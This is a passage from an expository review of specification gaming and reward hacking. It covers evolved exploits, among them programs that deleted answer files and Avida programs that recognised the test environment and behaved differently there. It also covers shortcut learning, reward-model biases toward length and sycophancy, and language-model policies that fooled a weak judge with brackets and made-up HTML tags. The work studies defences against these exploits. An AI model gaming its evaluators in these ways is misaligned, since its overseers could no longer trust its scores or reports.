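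Lehman and colleagues describe an exploit from work on this system. To save computation, the simulator treated robots with fewer cells as more stable and simulated them in longer time steps. Some robots evolved to have so few cells, and therefore such long time steps, that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The force that pushed the cells back out made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers added damping, raised the minimum size and changed how the simulator set its time step.

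A vibrating clump of cells is much simpler than a gait, and a CPPN can reach it easily because a single threshold on distance from the centre shrinks the whole body at once. In the direct encoding that Cheney and colleagues used for comparison, each of the 1,000 voxels had five values, one of which decided whether it existed. If half the voxels existed at the start, the search would have to remove almost 500 of them separately to leave a small clump. Fewer removals may be enough, because the published method keeps only the most central piece of a disconnected body. If the same rule applied to the directly encoded robots, the search would only have needed to remove the voxels immediately around a small central clump.

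Each encoding had 35 runs of 1,000 generations in the published experiments. The CPPN robots had large patches of one material that moved together, and they travelled much further than the directly encoded robots. The directly encoded robots barely improved, and their materials still looked randomly scattered at the end. The paper does not mention the time-step exploit, so it gives no exploit rate for either encoding. As with the fooling images, a direct encoding that rarely produces exploits may just be bad at raising the score by any method.

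The researchers also tested three penalties. Each multiplied the distance travelled by a factor that fell as the number of voxels, muscle voxels or touching faces rose. For example, a robot that filled 400 of its 1,000 voxels kept 60% of its score under the first penalty. The penalties changed how the robots moved, and bouncing, upright jumping and a wing-like flapping evolved only with a penalty. Robots travelled about the same distance under most of the scoring rules, although the penalty on muscle reduced it significantly.

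If the time-step fault had still been present, a penalty on voxels would have encouraged the exploit, since a robot with five voxels keeps 99.5% of its score. But such a penalty favours smaller bodies, which don't necessarily have shorter descriptions. A solid cube of 1,000 voxels is about as easy to describe as a single voxel, and a CPPN produces both easily.

### Programs that passed their tests

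GenProg, a program-repair system, produced the empty-list routine. A program is already a generative description, because a loop runs the same lines many times. But this exploit needed no repetition, because the routine returned an empty list instead of doing the task.

A complete program that returns an empty list is far shorter than one that sorts. The comparison is less clear when the search starts from an existing routine. The buggy routine sorted correctly some of the time, so the right repair may have been a one-line change, but making the routine stop early may also take only one line. The two solutions would then be about equally simple given the starting program, but the exploit would still have an advantage because many different edits can make a routine return nothing, while perhaps only a few can correct a particular bug.

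Another GenProg experiment limited how much processor time a program could use. The search produced programs that slept forever, which takes a single instruction and uses no processor time.

In related work on program repair, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although all of them were plainly broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks to every program when the files were missing. The deletion was simple, but the other programs scored just as well without containing it, whatever their length. The score could no longer distinguish between programs, so any bias toward particular programs came from how the search generated and copied them.

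Lehman and colleagues report that in these cases, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours eventually led to properly repaired programs, so the easy exploits did run out.

### Are loopholes simpler than the goal?

Lehman and colleagues claim that loopholes are often "functionally simpler" than the goal. This fits most of these cases and several others in their collection.

| Task | Exploit | Intended solution |
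|---|---|---|
| Stop an aircraft landing on a carrier | Apply a force so large that the stored number overflows to zero | Adjust the braking pressure throughout the landing |
| Win five-in-a-row on an infinite board | Play so far away that the opponent's program runs out of memory | Play well |
| Find a low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms | Put every atom at the same point | Find a new molecule like a buckyball |
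| Design a system of lenses | Make one lens over 20 metres thick | Use lenses that someone could build |

Most of these exploits push a number to an extreme or set many numbers equal, and both have short descriptions. In the board game, the encoding made enormous coordinates easy to produce, because the player's network chose its move through units with an exponential activation function. A hard restriction to squares near the existing pieces would have prevented the winning move, with little effect on legitimate play, where distant moves are rarely useful.

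The evidence for the general claim is still weak. Lehman and colleagues do not measure simplicity, and people judged these exploits to be simple after seeing them. Almost any exploit looks obvious once someone has explained it. Lehman and colleagues warn about this hindsight bias when they discuss surprise, but it applies equally to simplicity. The claim also becomes impossible to test if "simpler" just means "what evolution found first".

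One case has better evidence, although its result was a legitimate solution and not an exploit. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook design connects each light sensor to the opposite wheel, so that the robot steers towards the light with small corrections. Many of the evolved robots instead reached the light by spinning. The researchers found that a very large part of the space of genotypes produced spinning, while the textbook design needed a delicate balance and took up a tiny part. A person would call the textbook design simpler, and its path is easier to describe, but the search favoured the behaviour that more genotypes produced. Spinning also coped better with differences between individual robots, so the number of genotypes was not its only advantage.

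A short solution can also be legitimate. Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on a multiplexer problem, in which a program has to pass on one selected input. Some of the evolved solutions seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected a scoring error, but the solutions gave the right answer in every possible case. They used the order in which the logic engine evaluated the rules as part of the computation, so they needed fewer rules.

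### Networks that ignored their inputs

A preference for simplicity may have caused an exploit in work by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune on networks that learn during their lifetimes. Each network encountered a series of objects and had to learn from reward and punishment which were safe to eat. The experimenters changed which objects were poisonous in every generation so that networks could not inherit the answers.

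Networks with almost no connections or internal neurons did well because the experimenters had presented food and poison in strict alternation. A network could succeed by doing the opposite of its last rewarded action, without using any information about the objects. Randomising the order easily solved the problem.

This exploit needs much less structure than learning to tell the objects apart, so a penalty on the number of connections would have pushed evolution towards it. Lehman and colleagues do not mention such a penalty, so the anecdote alone does not establish that simplicity pressure caused the exploit. The networks' emptiness does suggest some such pressure, because a network can also ignore an object while keeping many connections that have no effect. But starting the search with nearly empty networks could also leave them nearly empty.

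### Exploits that needed extra detail

The best case for simplicity bias as a protection comes from geophysics. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues tried to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. They scored each candidate structure with a standard criterion based on how the waves align. Evolution found structures with very high scores, but an expert immediately rejected them because they were chaotic piles of angular rocks.

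Presumably many different structures can produce well-aligned echoes, and the disordered ones far outnumber those a geologist would accept. This resembles the theoretical case in which there are a thousand long exploits and one shorter intended solution. An encoding that built rock in layers would have made the chaotic piles unlikely, but it could also have produced neat layers in the wrong places, which would be harder for an expert to spot.

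In an experiment with Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves and compete, the exploit was more complex than the behavior the experimenter wanted. Charles Ofria wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

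This exploit required a program to recognise the test and respond to it, whereas the intended result required no new behaviour. Selection favoured the extra instructions because faster programs left more copies. Ofria then used the same random inputs in the test as in the normal environment. The programs now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, and one that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test. This second exploit was arguably simpler than the first because it didn't depend on recognising anything, so the search had not found the exploits in order of simplicity.

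A team at the University of Freiburg used evolution to play the Atari game Q\*bert and found a bug that even developers of the game had not known about. When the player completed the first level in a particular way, the game failed to move on, the platforms blinked and the score kept rising. This raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The exploit starts with an exact sequence of moves, which is probably why decades of human play had not exposed it, but after that the player could wander almost aimlessly. A preference for simple behaviour might have delayed the discovery, but it would have had to be extremely strong to outweigh a score forty times higher.

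Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish between signals of two different frequencies. After 5,000 generations it worked perfectly, but only on that chip and at the temperature of the laboratory. It got worse when Thompson disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate success that exceeded expectations. For a designer who wanted a circuit that would work on any such chip, it would be an exploit. A full description of how the circuit works would have to include that chip's physical quirks, but the genotype did not have to store them because the chip supplied them. Similarly, a program that reads its answers from a file does not have to store them itself.

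Evolution can also lengthen a description without making the behaviour more complex. Programs bred by genetic programming tend to accumulate code that does nothing. Mutations to this code are harmless, so a bloated program is more likely to have offspring that work as well as it does. These programs sit on flat optima because they are long. Even without bloat, evolution does not reliably settle on the shortest version of a function. Avida populations that evolved the ability to test whether two numbers are equal used between 17 and 43 instructions to do it.

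### Programs that generate solutions

FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, use a language model to write and revise programs and an automatic evaluator to score the results. In many of their mathematical tasks, the program constructs the answer, so it acts as a generative encoding.

In the carbon problem, a simplicity bias could favour the exploit. A buckyball has 60 atoms, so a direct encoding needs 180 coordinates. To put all the atoms at one point, a direct search has to make 60 positions agree, while a program can set one position and use it 60 times. A buckyball also has a fairly short program because it is highly symmetric, but the exploit's program is shorter. If the evaluator accepts both and gives the pile of atoms a better energy, program search should reach the pile sooner than a direct search would. The defence lies in the evaluator, as it did in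 the original case. The physicists changed their energy model to forbid atoms from sharing a point, but evolution found a second arrangement that broke another physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

Using a language model to propose programs also changes which programs the search is likely to find. GenProg edited code at random, so it was more likely to find exploits that many different edits could produce. A language model is more likely to propose code that resembles its training data, whether that code solves the task or cheats the test.

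Dharna and colleagues argue that foundation models, which learn from internet-scale data, have not solved the older problem of exploits and can make it worse. In one of their illustrations, a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter could hide things under tables or in the wrong cabinets. Hiding is simpler than tidying in one important respect, because the robot does not need to know where anything belongs. Their collection also includes an actual case that is harder to classify, in which a video game agent appeared to succeed by seeking out drug-induced hallucinations within the game. Someone who knows the game can describe this exploit briefly, but the agent still had to find the drug and take it, which involves much more than returning an empty list.

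### How the anecdotes were chosen

Lehman and colleagues asked digital evolution researchers for stories through mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Many of the 32 are legitimate solutions that surprised people or similarities to biology, rather than exploits. Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes, including 16 new first-hand accounts and 10 taken from public descriptions. They mostly leave out staged tests of whether a model will misbehave, and do not try to list every known case.

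This kind of selection probably exaggerates how simple exploits are. A creature that falls over makes a good story, and anyone can see what went wrong. The swarm controllers that had evolved to fit many small errors in a simulator are unlikely to become an anecdote. Intricate exploits may also go unreported because experimenters don't recognise them. Some selection works in the other direction, because people who collect surprises will prefer a strange exploit to a dull one.

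Neither collection shows how often exploits occur, because the accounts seldom include the number of runs that ended without one. The report on Krčah's towers, for example, gives the frequency only as "occasionally". Lehman and colleagues think the most common source of surprise in their field is probably the gap between what experimenters meant to select and what they did select. This is an informed impression about surprises, and it is little help in estimating how often a typical run goes wrong. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers as a next step.

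A survey would not isolate the effect of the encoding, because none of the anecdotes includes a matched run with a direct encoding that counted exploits. But the faults are well documented, so an experimenter could reintroduce one. They could, for example, restore the time-step fault in the soft-robot simulator, evolve robots with a CPPN and with a direct encoding, and count how many of each shrink to a few cells. The robots compared would need to have similar scores, since the directly encoded ones might otherwise avoid the exploit only because they had barely evolved.

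## Experiments on supervised networks and reward models

Supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, allows more controlled tests than the anecdotes. An experimenter can build a simple rule and a complex rule into the same data and then check which one the network has learned. The network has learned a shortcut if its rule predicts well in training but is not the one the designer intended. Training accuracy is the proxy reward in these tests.

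### Digits stacked on vehicles

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argued against simplicity bias, saying that earlier work had discussed only its benefits. In one of their datasets, each picture has a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Pictures in one class show a zero above a car, and those in the other show a one above a truck. Either half is nearly enough to tell the classes apart. A network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

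The researchers trained four well-known image networks on 50,000 of these pictures. To find out which half each network used, they scrambled one half at a time. To scramble the digits, they replaced the digit in each test picture with one from another picture chosen at random, so that the digit carried no information about the class. The scores below measure how well the network separates the classes, with 1.0 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

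| Network | Nothing scrambled | Vehicles scrambled | Digits scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The networks had learned the digits and essentially nothing about the vehicles. Two other choices of digits and vehicles gave the same result. Scrambling the vehicles did not lower the networks' confidence either, so they classified a zero above a truck as confidently as a zero above a car. A monitor that flags low confidence would miss this failure.

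Nothing in the data makes the digits the wrong feature to use, though. The simplicity bias led every network to a shortcut if the designer wanted a vehicle classifier, but it kept every network from using the vehicles as a shortcut if the designer wanted a digit reader. This is what one would expect if the effect of the bias depends on whether the exploit or the intended solution is simpler.

### One threshold or four

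The digits were also slightly more reliable than the vehicles, which might explain part of the preference. Shah and colleagues removed this difference in artificial datasets where each input is a list of numbers. In the simplest kind of feature, the number is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one threshold separates them. In a more complex kind, the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, so separating them takes four thresholds. The researchers count a feature as simpler if it needs fewer thresholds.

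Each kind of feature predicts the class perfectly, and networks trained without the one-threshold feature learned the banded ones to 100% accuracy. But when the one-threshold feature was present, the networks used only that, even when there were 249 banded features. In the weighting model, having 249 alternatives of equal length gives the banded features an advantage of about eight bits, which was evidently too little to make up for their greater complexity.

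Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. The data contain one feature that needs a single threshold, one with three bands, and many columns of noise. After a few steps of training, the weights on the banded feature have hardly moved from their random starting values, and the weights on the simple feature are larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs.

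This is probably because of how the two features are distributed. The simple feature is higher on average for one class than for the other, so the first step of training already moves its weights in a useful direction. The banded feature has the same average in both classes, because one class sits in the middle band and the other is split evenly between the two sides, so the first step gives its weights almost no direction. By the time those weights could start to grow, the network has removed most of the error using the simple feature.

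This ordering depends on the learner, since a CPPN with a sine node might produce evenly spaced bands almost as easily as a single threshold.

### A simple feature that is sometimes wrong

In the experiments so far, both rules earned the same score. Shah and colleagues also ran an experiment in which no rule based on the simple feature alone could exceed 95% accuracy, and paired that feature with 49 seven-band features that were always right. Networks trained on only the banded features reached about 100% accuracy on new data. Networks trained on both kinds of feature reached only 94% to 95%, and scrambling the simple feature dropped their accuracy to chance. The researchers tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network, and even the best ones gave this result.

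The networks' accuracy on the training data was higher, at 98% to nearly 100%, because they had memorised many of the cases in which the simple feature was wrong. A simple rule with memorised exceptions therefore got almost the full training score, much like the earlier hybrid program that returned one memorised answer and nine empty lists. Heavier weight decay prevented the memorising, and training accuracy then stayed at 95% even after ten million updates, although a perfect rule was available. The stronger soft bias thus kept the networks on a lower-scoring solution, which is good if that solution is the intended one but bad if it is the shortcut.

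Some standard remedies did not help. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made no difference. Combining several networks also made no difference when the simple feature was unreliable, because they all relied on it and made the same mistakes. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately disturbed examples, made the networks somewhat more robust but did not get them to use the complex features.

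Changing the starting weights had more effect. A network that first learned the banded features and then trained on data that also contained the simple feature used both kinds. Earlier training can therefore partly protect a complex solution, which is relevant to fine-tuning language models.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the misleading features in real data, such as the background of a photograph, tend to be simple. They call this a hypothesis, and their experiments do not test it, because the researchers chose which features would be simple.

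### Learning a different bias

These experiments vary the features and keep the bias roughly fixed. Teney and colleagues came closest to varying the bias itself, by learning the activation function. They tried this method on the image tasks described earlier and on three types of problem where they expected the simplicity bias to be harmful.

One was tabular data, such as records with dates and categories, where a small change in an input can change the answer abruptly. On 16 datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees. Learned activation functions closed the gap, and learning a separate curve for each input column sometimes put the networks ahead. The best level of complexity varied by dataset. On some, simple functions were best, and ReLUs did quite well.

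Another was arithmetic with remainders, such as adding two numbers and finding the remainder after dividing by 27. ReLU networks often memorise the training examples long before they get new ones right. Networks with a learned curve that resembled a sine wave learned to add this way about ten times faster. A single curve learned on 22 arithmetic tasks at once gave an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLUs.

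The experiment on shortcuts used pictures much like those of Shah and colleagues, with digits and photographs side by side, but with ten classes instead of two. A ReLU network used the digits and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Teney and colleagues then learned one activation function for networks that should use the digits and another for networks that should use the photographs. Each function made the networks rely more on the intended part of the picture, with no change to the training pictures. This is good evidence that the bias plays a causal role in which shortcut a network learns.

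But accuracy on the photographs remained below that of a network trained on photographs without digits, and with long enough training, the networks went back to relying mainly on the digits. If a policy behaves the same way, weakening its simplicity bias may only delay its use of a simple exploit.

The method also requires the designer to know in advance which feature the network should use. To learn the curve for photographs, the researchers used a validation set in which only the photographs were informative. A designer with such examples already knows what the shortcut is and could add them to the training data. The search for a curve rewarded accuracy on the chosen feature, regardless of how complex the resulting function was. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a designer weakened the simplicity bias without knowing which exploit to avoid.

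The two papers appear to conflict. Shah and colleagues swapped the ReLU for three other common activation functions, and the networks still relied entirely on the simplest feature. The alternatives were all smooth or nearly straight curves without repeated rises and falls, so they may share the ReLU's bias. The activation functions that Teney and colleagues learned could be much more irregular. Choosing a different common activation function probably can't change the bias very much.

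### How a shortcut gets into a reward model

In these image experiments, a shortcut leads to wrong answers on new pictures. A shortcut does more damage in a reward model, a network whose scores for a language model's responses serve as the proxy reward in training. Any shortcut the reward model learns becomes a flaw in the proxy that the language model can exploit.

A reward model usually learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one as better. Write r for the score it gives. In the standard method, named after Bradley and Terry, the probability that the first response is the better one is

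P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), where m = r(first) − r(second).

A margin m of 0 means even odds, and a margin of 2 means an 88% chance. Training raises the margins of the responses marked as better, and it can do this through any feature that correlates with the marks. If the response marked as better is the longer one in 70% of pairs, a reward model that only counts words is right 70% of the time, and a policy can raise its score by padding its responses.

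Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, treat this kind of reward hacking as shortcut learning. They list length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the common shortcuts. When they trained a reward model in the standard way, its scores correlated strongly with length and more weakly with tone and sycophancy.

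### Penalising named shortcuts

The PRISM method first measures each response on a list of possible shortcuts. A program counts the response's characters and measures how varied its words are, and the language model GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. PRISM then changes training in two ways.

- The method subtracts a small amount from the margin m when the two responses are alike on the listed features. Training then has to push harder on these pairs, where length or tone cannot explain why one response is better.
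- The method adds a penalty equal to the squared correlation between the scores and each listed feature, summed over the features. A correlation of 0.5 with length costs 0.25, and a correlation of 0.1 costs only 0.01, before a scaling factor.

The scaling factors were at most 0.1, so the subtraction could change a margin by at most 0.1. When the model considers either response in a pair equally likely to be preferred, that increases the gradient from the pair by only about 5%. The correlation penalty probably has a larger effect.

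Ye and colleagues trained PRISM, an eight-billion-parameter reward model, on about 800,000 pairs of responses. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, it picked the better response 87.8% of the time, averaged across four categories. A standard model with the same base and source of training data averaged 84.7%, and the best of the other methods for reducing reward hacking averaged 87.0%. PRISM did slightly worse on easy chat questions and gained most on reasoning. Its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Language models trained or selected with its scores won more comparisons against GPT-4 than models that used any of three other reward models, and their answers were not very long.

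The results on RM-Bench, which is designed to detect models that judge by style, are less clear. PRISM's overall score of 71.0 was the highest reported, against 70.1 for the next best, but its scores in the four subject areas average 73.1, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. On the hardest pairs it scored 46.9%, below five of the twelve other models and below the 50% expected from guessing, so some surface cue was apparently still misleading it. PRISM's list of shortcuts does not include formatting, such as headings and bullet points, so the reward model may have stopped using the listed shortcuts but still relied on formatting.

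A list can also include features that a reward model should presumably reward, such as helpfulness, which is among the features that Ye and colleagues measure and feed into the training. Even length is sometimes desirable, for example when a question needs a full proof.

### Testing each example by editing it

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the reward model currently depends on surface features in each pair of responses. Fixed rules change the presentation of the better response but keep its content. They remove headings, bullet points and repeated sentences, shorten padded answers, and tone down confident or flattering phrases. For mathematics and code, the rules must leave every number in place.

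The current reward model then scores the edited response against the same rejected one. If the margin changes a lot, the model was relying on presentation, and the pair gets less weight in that training step. The weight is 1 minus the average change in the margin, with an extra deduction if the edit makes the rejected response win. It never falls below 0.1. For example, if stripping the formatting reduces a margin from 1.2 to 0.7, the pair gets a weight of 0.5. A pair whose margin stays at 1.2 keeps its full weight, even if its better response is long and neatly formatted.

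Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen3 language model as reward models, with and without this weighting. The table gives the percentage of RM-Bench pairs that each reward model judged correctly.

| Reward model | Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Standard | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Standard | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 72.2 |
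| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 74.2 |

The gains are largest on the hard pairs, where surface features are unreliable, and the method barely lowers accuracy on the easy ones. We would expect this pattern if the weighting reduces reliance on shortcuts. Still, the smaller model's 50.0% is no better than guessing, so its gain came mainly from following misleading surface features less often. On two other benchmarks, the overall gains were between 0.1 and 2.6 points.

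Recomputing the weights more often gave steadily better results. When the researchers computed them only once, before training, the smaller model's overall score fell to 66.4%, lower than with standard training. They argue that a model has no settled shortcuts at that stage, so measuring then picks out the wrong examples. If this holds more generally, a designer can't find a reward model's shortcuts just by inspecting the data, because they also depend on what the model has learned so far.

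DynaCF does not need a score for each shortcut, but someone still has to write the editing rules, and DynaCF will miss any shortcut they don't cover. It also edits only the better response. Liu and colleagues did not train a language model on the resulting rewards, so their results show that the proxy is more accurate but not how much it would reduce hacking.

### Are these shortcuts simpler than quality?

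Neither PRISM nor DynaCF measures the complexity of any feature, so neither answers this. A reward model starts as a trained language model, and what counts as simple for it depends on what it has already learned. Length may therefore not be simpler than quality, even though one line of code can count characters and no short program can judge an argument. It is even less clear that sycophancy is simpler than quality, because to detect it a reward model has to infer what the user believes and compare that with the response, which may be no easier than checking a fact.

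Reward models may instead pick up length because it correlates with the preference labels in so many training pairs, in which case a learner with no simplicity bias would pick it up too. Shah and colleagues could separate these two explanations because they controlled how well each feature predicted the class, but researchers lack that control over preference data collected from people.

One result in the table suggests that simplicity may play a role. With standard training, the smaller Qwen3 model did much worse than the larger one on the hard pairs, though slightly better on the easy ones. Judging quality may take more of a small model's capacity, which would make it more likely to rely on surface features. However, this is weak evidence because the two models also differed in their training settings, including the maximum length of text they could process.

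A direct test would copy the design of the stacked pictures. An experimenter could build preference pairs in which the better response is always both correct and longer, train a reward model on them, and then test it on pairs where the longer response is wrong. Repeating this with questions that range from trivial to very hard would show whether the model relies more on length as correctness becomes harder to judge. If it does while the correlations stay fixed, simplicity is part of the explanation.

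### The cost of removing the bias

Defenders of simplicity bias can reply that networks would not generalise without it. If the network with seven yes-or-no inputs has seen the right answers for 100 of its 128 possible inputs, about 268 million functions (2²⁸) fit all of those answers but differ from one another on the other 28 inputs. For any unseen input, exactly half of these functions output yes. A learner that treated them all alike would have to guess on unseen inputs, however many examples it had seen. It would avoid simple shortcuts on those inputs, but it would not find the intended rule either.

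Teney and colleagues accept much of this reply. They write that the bias is clearly effective on average, and their image classification results support this, since learned activation functions hardly improved on ReLUs. On the arithmetic tasks, they also saw a possible drawback of learned activation functions. Some networks that used them got worse on new examples when training continued for a long time, whereas ReLU networks that had found the right rule kept it.

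The reply is weaker against a partial change to the bias. The learned curves replaced the bias with one that suited the task better, which improved generalisation on tabular data. In the experiment with the unreliable feature, the simplicity bias lowered accuracy on new data of the same kind. So some form of the bias is necessary, but the form in a standard network can be wrong for a given task.

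PRISM and DynaCF avoid most of the harm because they don't change the network's architecture. They make particular shortcuts less useful in training, so a reward model can still prefer simple features among those that remain. But DynaCF performed worse when the researchers reduced the weight of shortcut-prone pairs too much, because those pairs also contain real information about quality.

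## Experiments on policies trained by reinforcement learning

A policy trained by reinforcement learning produces its own examples by acting, whereas a supervised network learns from examples that someone else has chosen. Training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely, so it can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has tried it. A simplicity bias may therefore also affect which exploits are reinforced, because the policy may try simple behaviours first.

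### Linear policies and larger networks

A linear policy for a robot multiplies the sensor readings by a fixed table of numbers to get the commands for the joints. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained such policies on a standard set of simulated robots. Their method shifts all the numbers in the table by small random amounts, tries the opposite shift too, and moves the table towards whichever shift earned more reward. The linear policies learned about as efficiently as the best neural networks of the time. On the humanoid, one of the hardest robots in the set, some earned an average reward of over 11,500, then the highest reported.

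Limiting a policy to linear functions is a strict restriction, but these results show that linear policies can still achieve very high scores. The restriction does not necessarily remove exploits, though. Suppose a task rewards distance travelled and adds a bonus for every moment the robot stays upright. A policy that holds a stable pose and never walks receives the whole bonus, and a linear policy can probably learn to do that more easily than to walk.

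*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trains agents of increasing capacity on nine faulty proxy rewards in four environments, then scores them on the true reward. In its traffic example, the true reward combines commute time with acceleration, which stands for carbon emissions, and a faulty proxy gives the two the wrong weights. Other proxies measure the right goal with the wrong quantity, or measure it in only part of the environment. The paper looks for phase transitions, sudden qualitative shifts in behaviour as capacity increases.

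A network's capacity determines which functions it can compute, while its simplicity bias determines which of those functions training is likely to find. A larger network can compute more complicated functions and still have an equally strong bias towards simple ones. If an exploit appears only in large networks, it probably needs more capacity than small networks have. This suggests that the exploit is intricate, but it doesn't show that large networks have a weaker simplicity bias. Larger networks also tend to reach a higher proxy reward, which in the weighting model is like raising β. To isolate the effect of simplicity bias, an experimenter has to keep the network the same size and change only the bias.

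### A penalty on steep slopes

Ackermann and colleagues did this with a preference for flat optima. The gradient of the proxy reward points in the direction in which changing the parameters raises the reward fastest, and its length measures how steep the rise is. Their method, gradient regularisation, subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient, so that training favours places where the reward is high and the slope is gentle. Write L for the loss, which is the reward with its sign reversed. Each update has three parts:

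- Compute the gradient of L at the current parameters φ, and call it g₁.
- Move the parameters a tiny distance to φ + εg₁, compute the gradient again, and call it g₂.
- Return to φ and take a step of size η against the combined gradient g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

The difference between g₂ and g₁ measures how fast the slope is changing, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The method adds little computation because both gradients use the same sampled responses. In one set of experiments, generating the responses took 7.4 seconds per update, and the penalty added about a tenth of a second.

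A policy with a single parameter shows what the rule does. If J′ is the slope of the reward and J″ is the rate at which the slope changes, the step works out at about

ηJ′(1 − γJ″).

At the foot of a narrow peak the slope gets steeper, so J″ is positive and the step shrinks. If γJ″ is greater than 1, the policy moves away from the peak. Close to the top the slope levels off, so J″ is negative and the penalty speeds up the climb. In this simplified case, gradient regularisation discourages a policy from starting up a sharp peak but does not remove it from one it has nearly reached. Real networks have many parameters and noisy gradients, so they may behave differently.

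### From a flat optimum to an accurate proxy

Ackermann and colleagues argue in three steps that flat optima should make the proxy reward more accurate. The first step, which they take from earlier work, is that penalising the gradient leads training to flat optima.

The second step moves from parameters to responses. A small change in the parameters changes the policy's responses slightly, so if the proxy reward barely falls under any such change, the proxy reward cannot be very sensitive to small differences between responses. Two responses form a sharp pair if they are at most a distance δ apart but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. The researchers prove an upper limit on how often the policy produces sharp pairs, and the limit is lower for flatter and wider optima.

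The third step assumes that the true reward changes gradually, by at most M per unit of distance. Two responses that are δ apart can then differ in true reward by at most Mδ. If K is larger than Mδ, the proxy must be exaggerating the difference. Write σ(m) for the Bradley–Terry probability that goes with a margin m between two rewards. The proxy's loss in predicting preferences then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

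2(σ(K) − σ(Mδ))² × P(sharp pair).

For example, if Mδ = 0.5 and K = 3, the true preference between two similar responses is at most 62%, but the proxy implies more than 95%. If a tenth of all pairs are like this, the proxy's excess loss is at least 0.02.

By this argument, sharp pairs cause errors, so having fewer of them removes one source of error, but a proxy without sharp pairs can still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that gives every empty answer full marks has no sharp pairs among empty answers, yet it is wrong about all of them. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might favour optima that are flat but wrong, in which case it could even cause reward hacking, and a small gradient would be a misleading sign of safety. They saw no such case in their experiments and know of no proxy reward with this property, though the sorting test that accepts an empty list may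 be one.

The assumptions also match language models only loosely. The proof covers policies that choose actions from a continuous range with Gaussian noise, whereas a language model chooses words. The proof also requires a measure of distance under which similar responses have similar true rewards. Distance in meaning may work for essays, but changing one digit can make a correct mathematical answer wrong. The researchers acknowledge both problems and rely on experiments to show that the method works in practice.

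### Policies trained against a weak judge

The clearest case of reward hacking in their experiments used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The policies were small Qwen2.5 language models. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, had the correct answer and graded each response for correctness from 1 to 5. The researchers compared gradient regularisation with the usual precaution, a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the model it started from. They also trained policies on a rule that checked the answer exactly. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each policy solved.

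| Training | Exact rule, 0.5B policy | Exact rule, 1.5B policy | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the judge and no penalty, the larger policy ended up far worse than before training. Policies filled their answers with brackets and made-up HTML tags, which led the judge to give mistakenly high scores. In the smaller policy, the gradient norm grew as the hacking began, as the theory predicts. Gradient regularisation prevented most of the damage, although the larger policy's solve rate was still about 8 percentage points lower than with the exact rule.

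Using a stronger judge also helped. A policy trained on the weak judge with gradient regularisation did as well as one trained on a stronger judge without gradient regularisation.

The other main test used AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday instructions. The proxy was a reward model trained on preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano. GPT-4.1 Nano also compared the final responses with reference answers, and the table gives the percentage of these comparisons that each policy won.

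| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The gains from gradient regularisation are consistent but mostly modest. Except for the GSM8K accuracies, which are measured against known answers, they show only that GPT-4.1 Nano rated the policies' outputs as better. If GPT-4.1 Nano rates confident nonsense highly, a policy that learned to produce it would count as a success.

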